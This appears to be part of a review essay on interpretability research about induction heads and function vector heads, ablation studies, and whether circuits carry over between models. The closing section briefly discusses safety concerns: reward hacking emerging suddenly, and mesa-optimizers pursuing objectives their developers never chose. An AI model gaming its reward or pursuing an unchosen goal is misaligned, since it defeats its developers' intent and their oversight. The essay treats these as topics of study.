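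Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads help with few-shot learning by prefix matching and copying. But a head's attention to the labels might serve some other function, and blocking that attention would stop that too. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may also contribute.

### From examples to a vector

Two groups had already found such a purpose in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, condensed the examples in a prompt into a single "task vector", taken from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, typically an arrow before the missing answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, also looked for the attention heads that supply the information.

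The researchers first experimented on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged its residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the stream while the model read a new word with no examples. Adding it at layer 12 made GPT-J produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

To find out which heads were responsible, they scored every head in the following way:

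1. Collect prompts that demonstrate a task and that the model completes correctly. Record the head's output at the last token of each prompt and take the average. The average should keep what the prompts have in common, which is the task, and lose most of what is particular to each.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:". These no longer show what the task is.
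3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and record the probability of the correct answer, "late".
4. Run it again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record the probability again.
5. Subtract the first probability from the second, and average the difference over many prompts and tasks.

The result is the head's function vector score:

FV(h) = average of [ p(correct, with h's output replaced) − p(correct) ]

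If the probability of "late" rises from 0.02 to 0.07, that prompt contributes 0.05 to the average. A high score means the head's output alone can restore some of what the shuffling destroyed. It doesn't show that the model needs the head, since other heads might supply the same information.

Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. They summed these heads' average outputs on a task to get that task's function vector, then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

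| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only cases that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector recovers. Choosing particular heads made a large difference. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream, as in the first experiment, gave only 9.5% with no examples.

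The vectors also worked in text unlike the original prompts. Given 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

A function vector can't contain the answer, because the same vector works for every input word. It often favours the kind of word the task calls for, but Todd and colleagues found that this preference alone did not reproduce the vector's effect. Adding the vector in late layers did little, which suggests that the layers after the vector is added have to find the answer. It is less clear how examples turn into such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, and describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

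Function vector heads and induction heads can look identical on an attention map. In a few-shot prompt, an induction head at the last colon attends to whatever followed the earlier colons, which is the example answers. Todd and colleagues found that the function vector heads they identified also attend mainly to the example answers. But an induction head's output raises the logit of an answer it attends to, while a function vector head's output carries information about the task. Some, but not all, of the function vector heads they identified also attended like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

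Other researchers have since extended the method. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) applies it to prompts that convey the task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds candidate heads by measuring how far a head's output differs from the prediction of a general model of its average behaviour, without patching or corrupted prompts.

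### Separating the two kinds of head

If some heads do both jobs, removing the strongest induction heads also removes some function vector heads, and a drop in few-shot accuracy could come from losing either kind. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

The top 2% of heads on each score counted as that model's induction heads and function vector heads. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was between 5 and 15%. The function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the model's heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score.

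Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, and used 26 other tasks to calculate the function vector scores. They ran each experiment in two ways. In the first, they removed the highest-scoring heads of one type, either induction or function vector. In the second, they did the same but spared any head in the top 2% for the other type.

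In the first version, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. Removing function vector heads lowered it even more, especially in the larger models. In the second version, the effect of removing induction heads largely disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, it was about the same as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did serious damage. Removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects only in the smallest model.

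In models with more than 345 million parameters, the token-loss difference instead depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their conclusions and those of Olsson and colleagues mainly to the choice of measure. The two studies are compatible on this point, because induction heads can account for much of the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text even if they aren't what a model uses to learn a task from ten examples.

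They also point to scale as a reason, but misdescribe the earlier work by Olsson and colleagues as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers. The 2022 study included models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and many of its models had MLP blocks. Only its ablations were limited to small models.

Findings on small models conflict. Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from models with up to six layers clearly reduced the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt report that in models below 160 million parameters, removing them made no more difference than removing random heads. Their smallest model, Pythia 70M, has six layers and MLP blocks, so it should be comparable with the largest small models from 2022. But Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero and held all attention patterns fixed, while Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output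 with an average and left the strongest function vector heads intact. It is unclear whether these differences explain the disagreement.

I think this study's result for induction heads is more informative than its result for function vector heads. The function vector score measures how much a head's output helps a model answer few-shot prompts, so heads chosen by that score are likely to matter for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens, so the comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. It is more surprising that a model can lose many of its strongest induction heads and do no worse than if it had lost random ones.

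The separation is also incomplete, because the experiment counts only the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads. It therefore treats a function vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction as one that doesn't do induction. This may not matter much, because induction scores drop quickly below the top-ranked heads. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more.

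How far this undermines Crosbie and Shutova's result is unclear. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the earlier ablations had an effect because some induction heads also act as function vector heads. The same objection applies to Sabry and Belz's ablations, which chose heads by prefix-matching score alone. But Yin and Steinhardt did not test Llama-3-8B or the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks. The right answer in those tasks is always one of the labels in the prompt, so copying could play a larger part than it does with antonyms or capital cities. Repeating the ablations on the pattern tasks while leaving the function vector heads intact would show which explanation is right.

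### Do induction heads become function vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens (Saldaña Ulloa 2026, *Reading Without a Reader*), so the two kinds of head appeared after roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues' models changed at close to the first of these points. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight snapshots per model, so these timings are approximate.

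Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually. Function vector heads appear later, so they are unlikely to explain the earliest gains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the first improvement and function vector heads add to it later. The only evidence that induction heads produce the first improvement is that the two coincide, which was also the weakness of the 2022 argument about the bump in the loss curve. Removing heads from fully trained models can't settle the matter, because a head may matter early in training and become dispensable later.

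Many of the heads that ended up with high function vector scores started out as induction heads. Their induction scores rose with those of the other induction heads, then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this.

The first is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this view, a model learns to copy first because copying is simpler, and some of its induction heads then develop into the more useful function vector heads. This fits the order in which the two types appear and the fact that induction heads turn into function vector heads but not the reverse. It doesn't explain why some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. Researchers could test it by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still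 form.

The second conjecture is that a function vector head combines induction with some other mechanism. Its induction score would then fall because its attention is divided between the two, even though it still does both. This would explain why induction scores and function vector scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt consider this conjecture harder to reconcile with their ablations, since removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still hurt few-shot accuracy. That objection is weaker if many of those heads still do some induction, which is possible because a head can fall outside the top 2% cut-off without having an induction score of zero.

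Neither conjecture explains what the remaining induction heads do in a fully trained model. They may still be doing what Elhage and colleagues first saw them do.

### Copying still depends on induction heads

Several later studies removed induction heads and found large effects, but on tasks where the answer appears in the prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models on sequences that a simple induction head could not predict. For example, a sequence might consist of the chunks a b c, b c a and c b a in random order. After c, the next token is a in the second chunk and b in the third. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed c cannot distinguish these two cases.

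The models learned to predict such sequences from context. When the researchers set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

Some induction heads in later layers had learned to attend to the right earlier occurrence of a repeated token, while those in early layers attended to all earlier occurrences. The same difference appeared in ordinary English. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and then returns to the Alamo, one later head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco" at the final "San", while an early head attended about equally to both.

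Saanum and colleagues traced part of this ability to a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that always attends to the previous token. Without this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it mostly lost the ability to pick those from the right kind of chunk. In the 2021 account, a previous-token head passes on the identity of one token. This one seems to pass on information that earlier layers have gathered about a longer stretch of text. The induction head evidently also gets the identity of the previous token from elsewhere.

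Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle. Several models from the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families favoured the word that had followed it in the list. Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly reduced this preference, while removing random heads usually increased it. The Llama models showed little preference to begin with.

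In a second task, each prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy a new list. In Llama and Qwen, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. The Mistral and Gemma models did not learn the task reliably. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads unimportant for few-shot accuracy in large models, but the results are compatible because the task here is copying. Few-shot accuracy is an average over the tasks researchers choose, so how much it depends on induction heads will vary with that choice.

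There is some doubt about which heads Bajaj and colleagues removed. They report an average induction score of 0.34 for the base Llama-3.1-8B. That would be strangely high for an average head, since Crosbie and Shutova found so few heads at 0.3 or above in the closely related Llama-3-8B. The two groups used different random sequences, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Even copying depends on more than induction heads. Saldaña Ulloa removed the top induction head from each of eight small models and compared the effect on a copying test with the effect of removing 24 random heads, one at a time. Removing the induction head had a clearly larger effect than removing a random head in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but only a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block from the same layer had a similar or larger effect than removing the induction head. In Pythia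 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

The comparison between attention and MLP blocks is uneven, because a whole block is a much bigger part of the model than one head, and other heads can also copy. Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction circuits contribute to the behaviour. The result still shows the limits of an account based on attention-only models.

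### Models that reuse their layers

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three models built in different ways. The first was a standard model with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The second was "grown" from four layers by repeatedly duplicating a block of middle layers during training and letting the copies develop separately. The third was "looped". It ran one block of eight layers twice on every pass, so 28 distinct layers did 36 layers' worth of processing. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

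In all three models, removing function vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance, and removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the standard model did. How much a model relies on induction heads for few-shot tasks therefore depends on more than its size.

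They also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain why the two measures disagree. After they removed 9% of the heads, the harm from losing function vector heads was substantial early in a text and stayed roughly constant, while the harm from losing induction heads grew as the text went on. The token-loss difference doesn't change when the damage is equal early and late, so a head could be important for predicting every part of a text and still appear irrelevant on that measure.

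The looped model shows the same problem with the measure. It scored better than the standard model on the token-loss difference because its loss fell more between early and late tokens. But its loss was higher throughout the text, and it had more room to improve because it started out worse.

In the grown model, duplication had multiplied the induction heads. Ten of its twelve strongest came from two heads that were already doing induction when the model had four layers. This might explain why the grown model depends more on its induction heads, but it can't explain why the looped model does too, since the looped model's top induction heads finished training with about the same average score as those in the standard model.

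## 2023 to 2026: Whether circuits found in one model hold in others

Kapl and colleagues found the same two kinds of head in three differently built models, but the models did not depend on them equally. Other comparisons between models are just as hard to summarise, because the result depends on whether the models must share a behaviour (such as completing a repeated name), a type of head (such as an induction head), or the whole circuit for a task, in which heads of the same types feed into one another in the same way.

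Models can complete repeated sequences using different mechanisms. State space models do so without attention heads. Two transformers could both have induction heads but form them differently, one through K-composition and the other through pointer arithmetic.

### Where induction heads turn up

Saldaña Ulloa tested eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and found induction heads in all of them. Prefix-matching scores ranged from 0.87 in Pythia 70M to 0.98 in Pythia 160M, whereas a random head would score about 0.01. Three organisations trained these models, so induction heads are not a product of one laboratory's methods.

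The score poorly predicted how much a model relied on the head, since the ablations had a clear effect in only three of these models. Models with higher scores tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 could be due to chance, given so few models.

Induction heads also appear in models that handle speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* studies SpiritLM, which takes in and produces both text and speech. Each speech token covers 25 milliseconds of sound. The prompt contains a written sentence, the same sentence spoken aloud, and a new written sentence for the model to speak. The researchers transcribe the model's speech with a separate speech recogniser and count the errors.

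Of the 50 heads in SpiritLM with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech, 25 were also in the top 50 on text. Removing all 50 speech heads greatly reduced the model's ability to learn the task from examples, and removing only the 25 that were not in the top 50 on text had a similar effect. Removing 50 random heads had little effect.

SpiritLM is weak evidence that induction heads emerge independently in speech models, because it began as Llama-2-7B, a text model that already had them. It is better evidence that such heads can adapt to a new kind of token. Llama-2-7B had higher scores on random text than SpiritLM did, so further training on speech may have weakened some of its induction heads. The ablation did not exclude function vector heads, so the damage may not come from losing induction alone.

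### Models of different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks: the names task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, completing a range of years, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each snapshot, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

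Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models learned the names task. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned that task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same rate as Pythia 160M.

The Pythia models' shared training setup could explain the agreement in timing. They all train on the same text in the same order, with the same number of tokens per step, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula would predict similar timing whatever the model's size.

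After the heads had formed, some gradually stopped performing their function, but the models did not get worse at the task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm for the names task stays the same while the heads that carry it out change, and that models of very different sizes use similar algorithms. The larger models' circuits contained more components.

A description of the heads' roles may stay accurate during training even if a list of the specific heads goes out of date. The roles can still differ between model families. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found heads of this type in Pythia too, but those mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly.

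### A model without attention heads

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Pythia 160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Both use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, so they differ mainly in architecture. Mamba has no attention heads to compare with Pythia's, and the two models' individual neurons showed almost no similarity.

The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders on both models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Here each vector had 768 numbers and each dictionary had 24,576 features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular punctuation mark or a part of speech.

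For each feature in Pythia, Wang and colleagues found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. They repeated the comparison with a Pythia model trained from a different random starting point, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

| Compared with the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Mamba | 0.74 |
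| Pythia with a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made only slightly more difference than changing the random initialization. The matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in Pythia's fourth layer was most likely to match one around the eighth of Mamba's 24 layers.

The average correlation may overstate how much the two models have in common. The pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, which any two models with the same tokenizer might learn. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues argue that the features in such pairs can still share a theme even if different examples activate them most, but a shared theme is harder to check.

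Two models could have the same features but combine them differently, so comparing features reveals little about circuits. Wang and colleagues studied the circuit Mamba uses for induction and found it to be what they describe as structurally analogous to the one in transformers.

Wang and colleagues found a difference between the circuits in that Mamba often writes a token's information into its state one position late. A Mamba block mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, a step called a local convolution, then uses the mixture to update its state. In the sequence J R M J, information about the first J would enter the state when the model reaches R.

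This brings J and R together, so the convolution seems to do the job of a previous-token head, much like the built-in delay in H3. The circuits therefore carry out similar steps with quite different parts.

### From Chinchilla to three models with a billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Tom Lieberum and colleagues, reported mixed results from an early test on a large model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how the model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and other standard methods worked at this scale, and the researchers identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks that produced the letter.

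Explaining these heads was harder. Their queries and keys seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item". This explanation fitted ordinary questions, but only partly accounted for what the heads did when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random labels. The study looked at a single model, so it did not test whether the same circuit appears in other models.

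Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, made that comparison between three open models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on a newer collection of web text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP "experts", in this case 8 out of 64.

Xu chose heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured how often the model's most likely next token was still correct. The table gives the results for the names task, with changes in percentage points. A positive change means the model did better after the heads' outputs were replaced.

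| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads removed | Induction heads removed | Name movers removed | S-inhibition heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

(S-inhibition heads are the ones that steer name movers away from the repeated name.)

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over to new models but the circuits do not, so researchers should search for a task's circuit again in every model.

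The large effect in Pythia does not look like general damage, because removing the same previous-token heads made no difference to its accuracy on the task with years. Removing induction heads had little effect in any of the models. In GPT-2 small, however, duplicate-token heads also detect the repeated name, and Xu did not remove those heads. If they do the same in these models, they could have compensated for the missing induction heads.

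### How different are the three models?

Xu's results suggest that the models have more in common than the conclusion implies. Removing S-inhibition heads reduced performance by almost the same amount in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE, it left accuracy unchanged, but the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The right name went from being about 50 times as probable as the wrong one to less than three times as probable. *Interpretability in the Wild* used logit difference as its main measure, and by that measure S-inhibition heads matter in all three models.

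Accuracy is especially hard to interpret for OLMoE. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% it gave the highest probability to some other word, such as a function word. Removing previous-token heads may have raised its accuracy by 26 points by making those other words less likely, rather than by improving its choice between the names.

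Backup heads also make it harder to tell whether a head causes the answer, because they can take over when other heads are removed. Removing Pythia's name movers slightly improved its accuracy, so Xu counts them as heads that have the right attention pattern but do not cause the answer. But GPT-2 small, where name movers were first identified, also did almost as well without them, so researchers who applied Xu's test there might have dismissed the original name movers.

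Some evidence suggests that Pythia has a similar backup. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 points when only the S-inhibition heads were removed, and the model began to score the wrong name above the correct one.

Xu also tested three other tasks: the task with years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and naming the city where one of two people lives when the prompt gives both their cities. The table shows the ablation that Xu treats as most important in each case.

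| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Years | Heads chosen for the task, −69 | Heads chosen for the task, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Sequences | Heads chosen for the task, −38 | Heads chosen for the task, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Cities | Heads chosen for the task, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

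The abstract claims that no two of these 12 results have both the same most important type of head and a comparable effect from removing it. The results on cities contradict this. Previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them reduced each model's accuracy by about two fifths.

The −81 for OLMo on sequences is also weaker evidence than it seems. All five heads that Xu removed were in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered the score by 57.5 points on average.

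Xu's best evidence against choosing heads by attention alone comes from Pythia on the cities task. The five heads that seemed most relevant attended to the right city, but nearly as much to the wrong one. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text. When Xu excluded all heads that do this and chose five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

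The same correction failed in OLMo, where some heads that mainly attend to the first token were needed for the task. Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time before drawing conclusions about a group, though backup heads can distort that test too.

### A discrepancy with GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. But Xu, using very similar sentences, reports 57%, little better than guessing, and says that the model cannot do the task.

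Both figures come from comparing the same two names, so the difference in measures does not explain the gap. Xu's stricter measure, whether the right name is the most likely of all tokens, gives an even lower 13%. Xu checked that every word in the prompts was a single token for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but does not mention checking this for GPT-2. Some names might have been split into several tokens, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

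The original figure is more credible because Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested models only on tasks they performed reasonably well, and included GPT-2 small on the names task. Xu's comparison of the three larger models does not depend on the GPT-2 result, but the paper is a single-author preprint, and an unexplained discrepancy on the field's best-known example is a reason to wait for a replication.

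The comparison of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE also uses only one training run of each model. In an earlier experiment with six runs of a 51-million-parameter model, Xu found that different heads became induction heads in different runs. Some of the differences between the models in the comparison could therefore come from chance in training, not from their architecture or data.

### Whether a task has its own circuit

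Comparing circuits between models makes most sense if each model has a distinct circuit for the task. Li and Subramani tested this within each of five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using six tasks, including names, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

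The circuits were consistent across examples. The task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components selected for an individual example with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with relevance patching.

To find out whether the circuits were also specific, Li and Subramani compared two kinds of damage:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average drop without another task's circuit

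Removing the circuit for an unrelated task hurt performance nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. The average difference between the two drops was 0.7 points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 points for those found with relevance patching.

MLP blocks explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B they make up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit, and in the two Gemma models they make up more than 90% of the circuits that EAP-IG found. Many tasks probably need the same few MLP blocks, so those blocks appear in the circuit for each of these tasks, and removing them harms performance on all of them.

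The two methods' circuits for one task also overlapped less (0.23) than EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks did (0.56). A researcher who used EAP-IG on one model and relevance patching on another could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models. If the researcher used one method for both models, the circuits might look alike only because both contain the blocks that every task needs.

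Li and Subramani also built circuits from individual MLP neurons. These were much more specific to their tasks than circuits built from whole components, which seem too coarse to isolate a task. But the neuron circuits typically covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a given example, so single neurons seem too variable to describe a task.

### When the wording changes

Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit still works when the task stays the same but the prompts change. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the number of people in a sentence, some changed active sentences to passive ones, and others replaced names with single letters. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

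They kept the top 5% of connections and measured faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and "nothing" means that every connection carries activations from a different prompt. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than nothing.

For each pair of variants, Rai and colleagues tested each variant's circuit on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

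| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one variant's circuit might contain the other's, or the two might only partly overlap. The total depends heavily on one task, since 101 of the pairs involve matching objects to boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for finding the object in the first box mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the prompt asked about the eighth box.

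Induction heads complete repeated sequences, and this was the only task on which every pair of circuits transferred in both directions. The task had only three variants, and each test compared circuits within one model, but the result held in all three models. This suggests that the induction circuit is an unusually favourable case, so its success is a poor basis for expecting circuits for other tasks to transfer.

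High faithfulness doesn't prove that a circuit carries out a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts about boxes in Llama, EAP-IG returned one circuit with faithfulness scores of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of the two separate circuits.

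A difference in method could explain why circuits for different tasks were interchangeable in Li and Subramani's study but not in Rai and colleagues'. Li and Subramani removed circuits made of whole components, while Rai and colleagues kept only selected connections and disabled the rest. If two tasks need the same MLP block, removing it will disrupt both, but keeping it will not make one task's circuit work for the other if the connections around it are wrong.

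### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can also have different connections and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a task close to the original induction rule. The model sees five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. Copying a rare token requires the same rule as copying a common one, so circuits that differ between bands may still use the same mechanism.

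They ran ACDC three times on each band, and three times on a mixture of all four, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits. Judged by their connections alone, the circuits seemed to specialise, and those for rare tokens were larger. Three further tests pointed the other way:

- Connections that ACDC had found for only one band also helped on the others.
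- In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Swapping internal activations between bands showed that the model could use them interchangeably.

Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so when either of two connections would be enough, small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm returns one of many equivalent circuits each time.

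To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations showed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests found different circuits that did different things.

Studies may disagree partly because of how researchers test circuits. Many keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, even if the discovery method selected only one. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and it hid the differences between circuits. Results also depended on the discovery algorithm. In models above 160 million parameters, circuits found by EAP-IG recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy,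 while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%.

This is a good argument against concluding that mechanisms differ just because their lists of connections do. It is weaker against the results of Rai and colleagues, who measured whether circuits worked on other variants and often found that they did not. The tasks also differ, since changing a token's frequency does not change the copying rule, whereas adding a third person to a sentence may require another step.

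It also does not settle whether Xu's three models share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues could exchange connections and activations because each comparison took place inside one model. Researchers cannot do this directly between Pythia and OLMo, because the same position in the two models' internal vectors need not mean the same thing. They would first have to describe the mechanism as a series of steps and then test each model for those steps, allowing that different heads may carry them out.

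## 2022 to 2026: The argument over tools, theory and usefulness for AI safety

Anthropic's researchers ultimately wanted reverse engineering to let people be confident that neural networks are safe. It would be of limited use for that if researchers had to start again with every model. Olsson and colleagues repeat an argument from the Circuits thread that if every species had an unrelated anatomy, anatomists would have little reason to study more than humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if models have little in common, interpretability researchers will have to concentrate on a few important ones and "hope they stop changing every year".

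Supporters and critics have both cited induction heads when arguing about whether this work is worth doing. By the end of 2025 Neel Nanda, who had worked on both of Anthropic's induction-head papers, was leading a team that had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal.

### Why Anthropic thought the heads mattered for safety

A capability that appears suddenly gives people little time to prepare for it. Olsson and colleagues mentioned that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, can emerge this way. They hoped that studying one sudden change closely would help them understand more dangerous ones. As far as they knew, nobody had given a mechanistic account of such a change in machine learning before.

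Theorists have since explained much of why induction heads form suddenly, and Aoyama and colleagues' formula roughly predicts when. But the safety concern in the 2022 paper is about behaviour that changes as models get larger. The induction bump happens during training, at about the same point in every model with at least two layers, so it wouldn't surprise anyone training a larger one. And few-shot accuracy, the ability that drew attention to GPT-3, rose gradually in Yin and Steinhardt's data.

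Safety researchers had a different concern, that if in-context learning can change a model's behaviour over the course of a prompt while its weights stay fixed, tests on short prompts may be a poor guide to its behaviour after a long one. This is a problem even if the model only recognises tasks it learned in training, because it may recognise the wrong task.

Some people suspected that in-context learning works by mesa-optimization, meaning that the model has learned to run an optimization algorithm. The fear is that such a model, called a mesa-optimizer, could pursue an objective its developers never chose. Olsson and colleagues reply that induction heads seem to be the main mechanism for in-context learning in small models, and write that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers."

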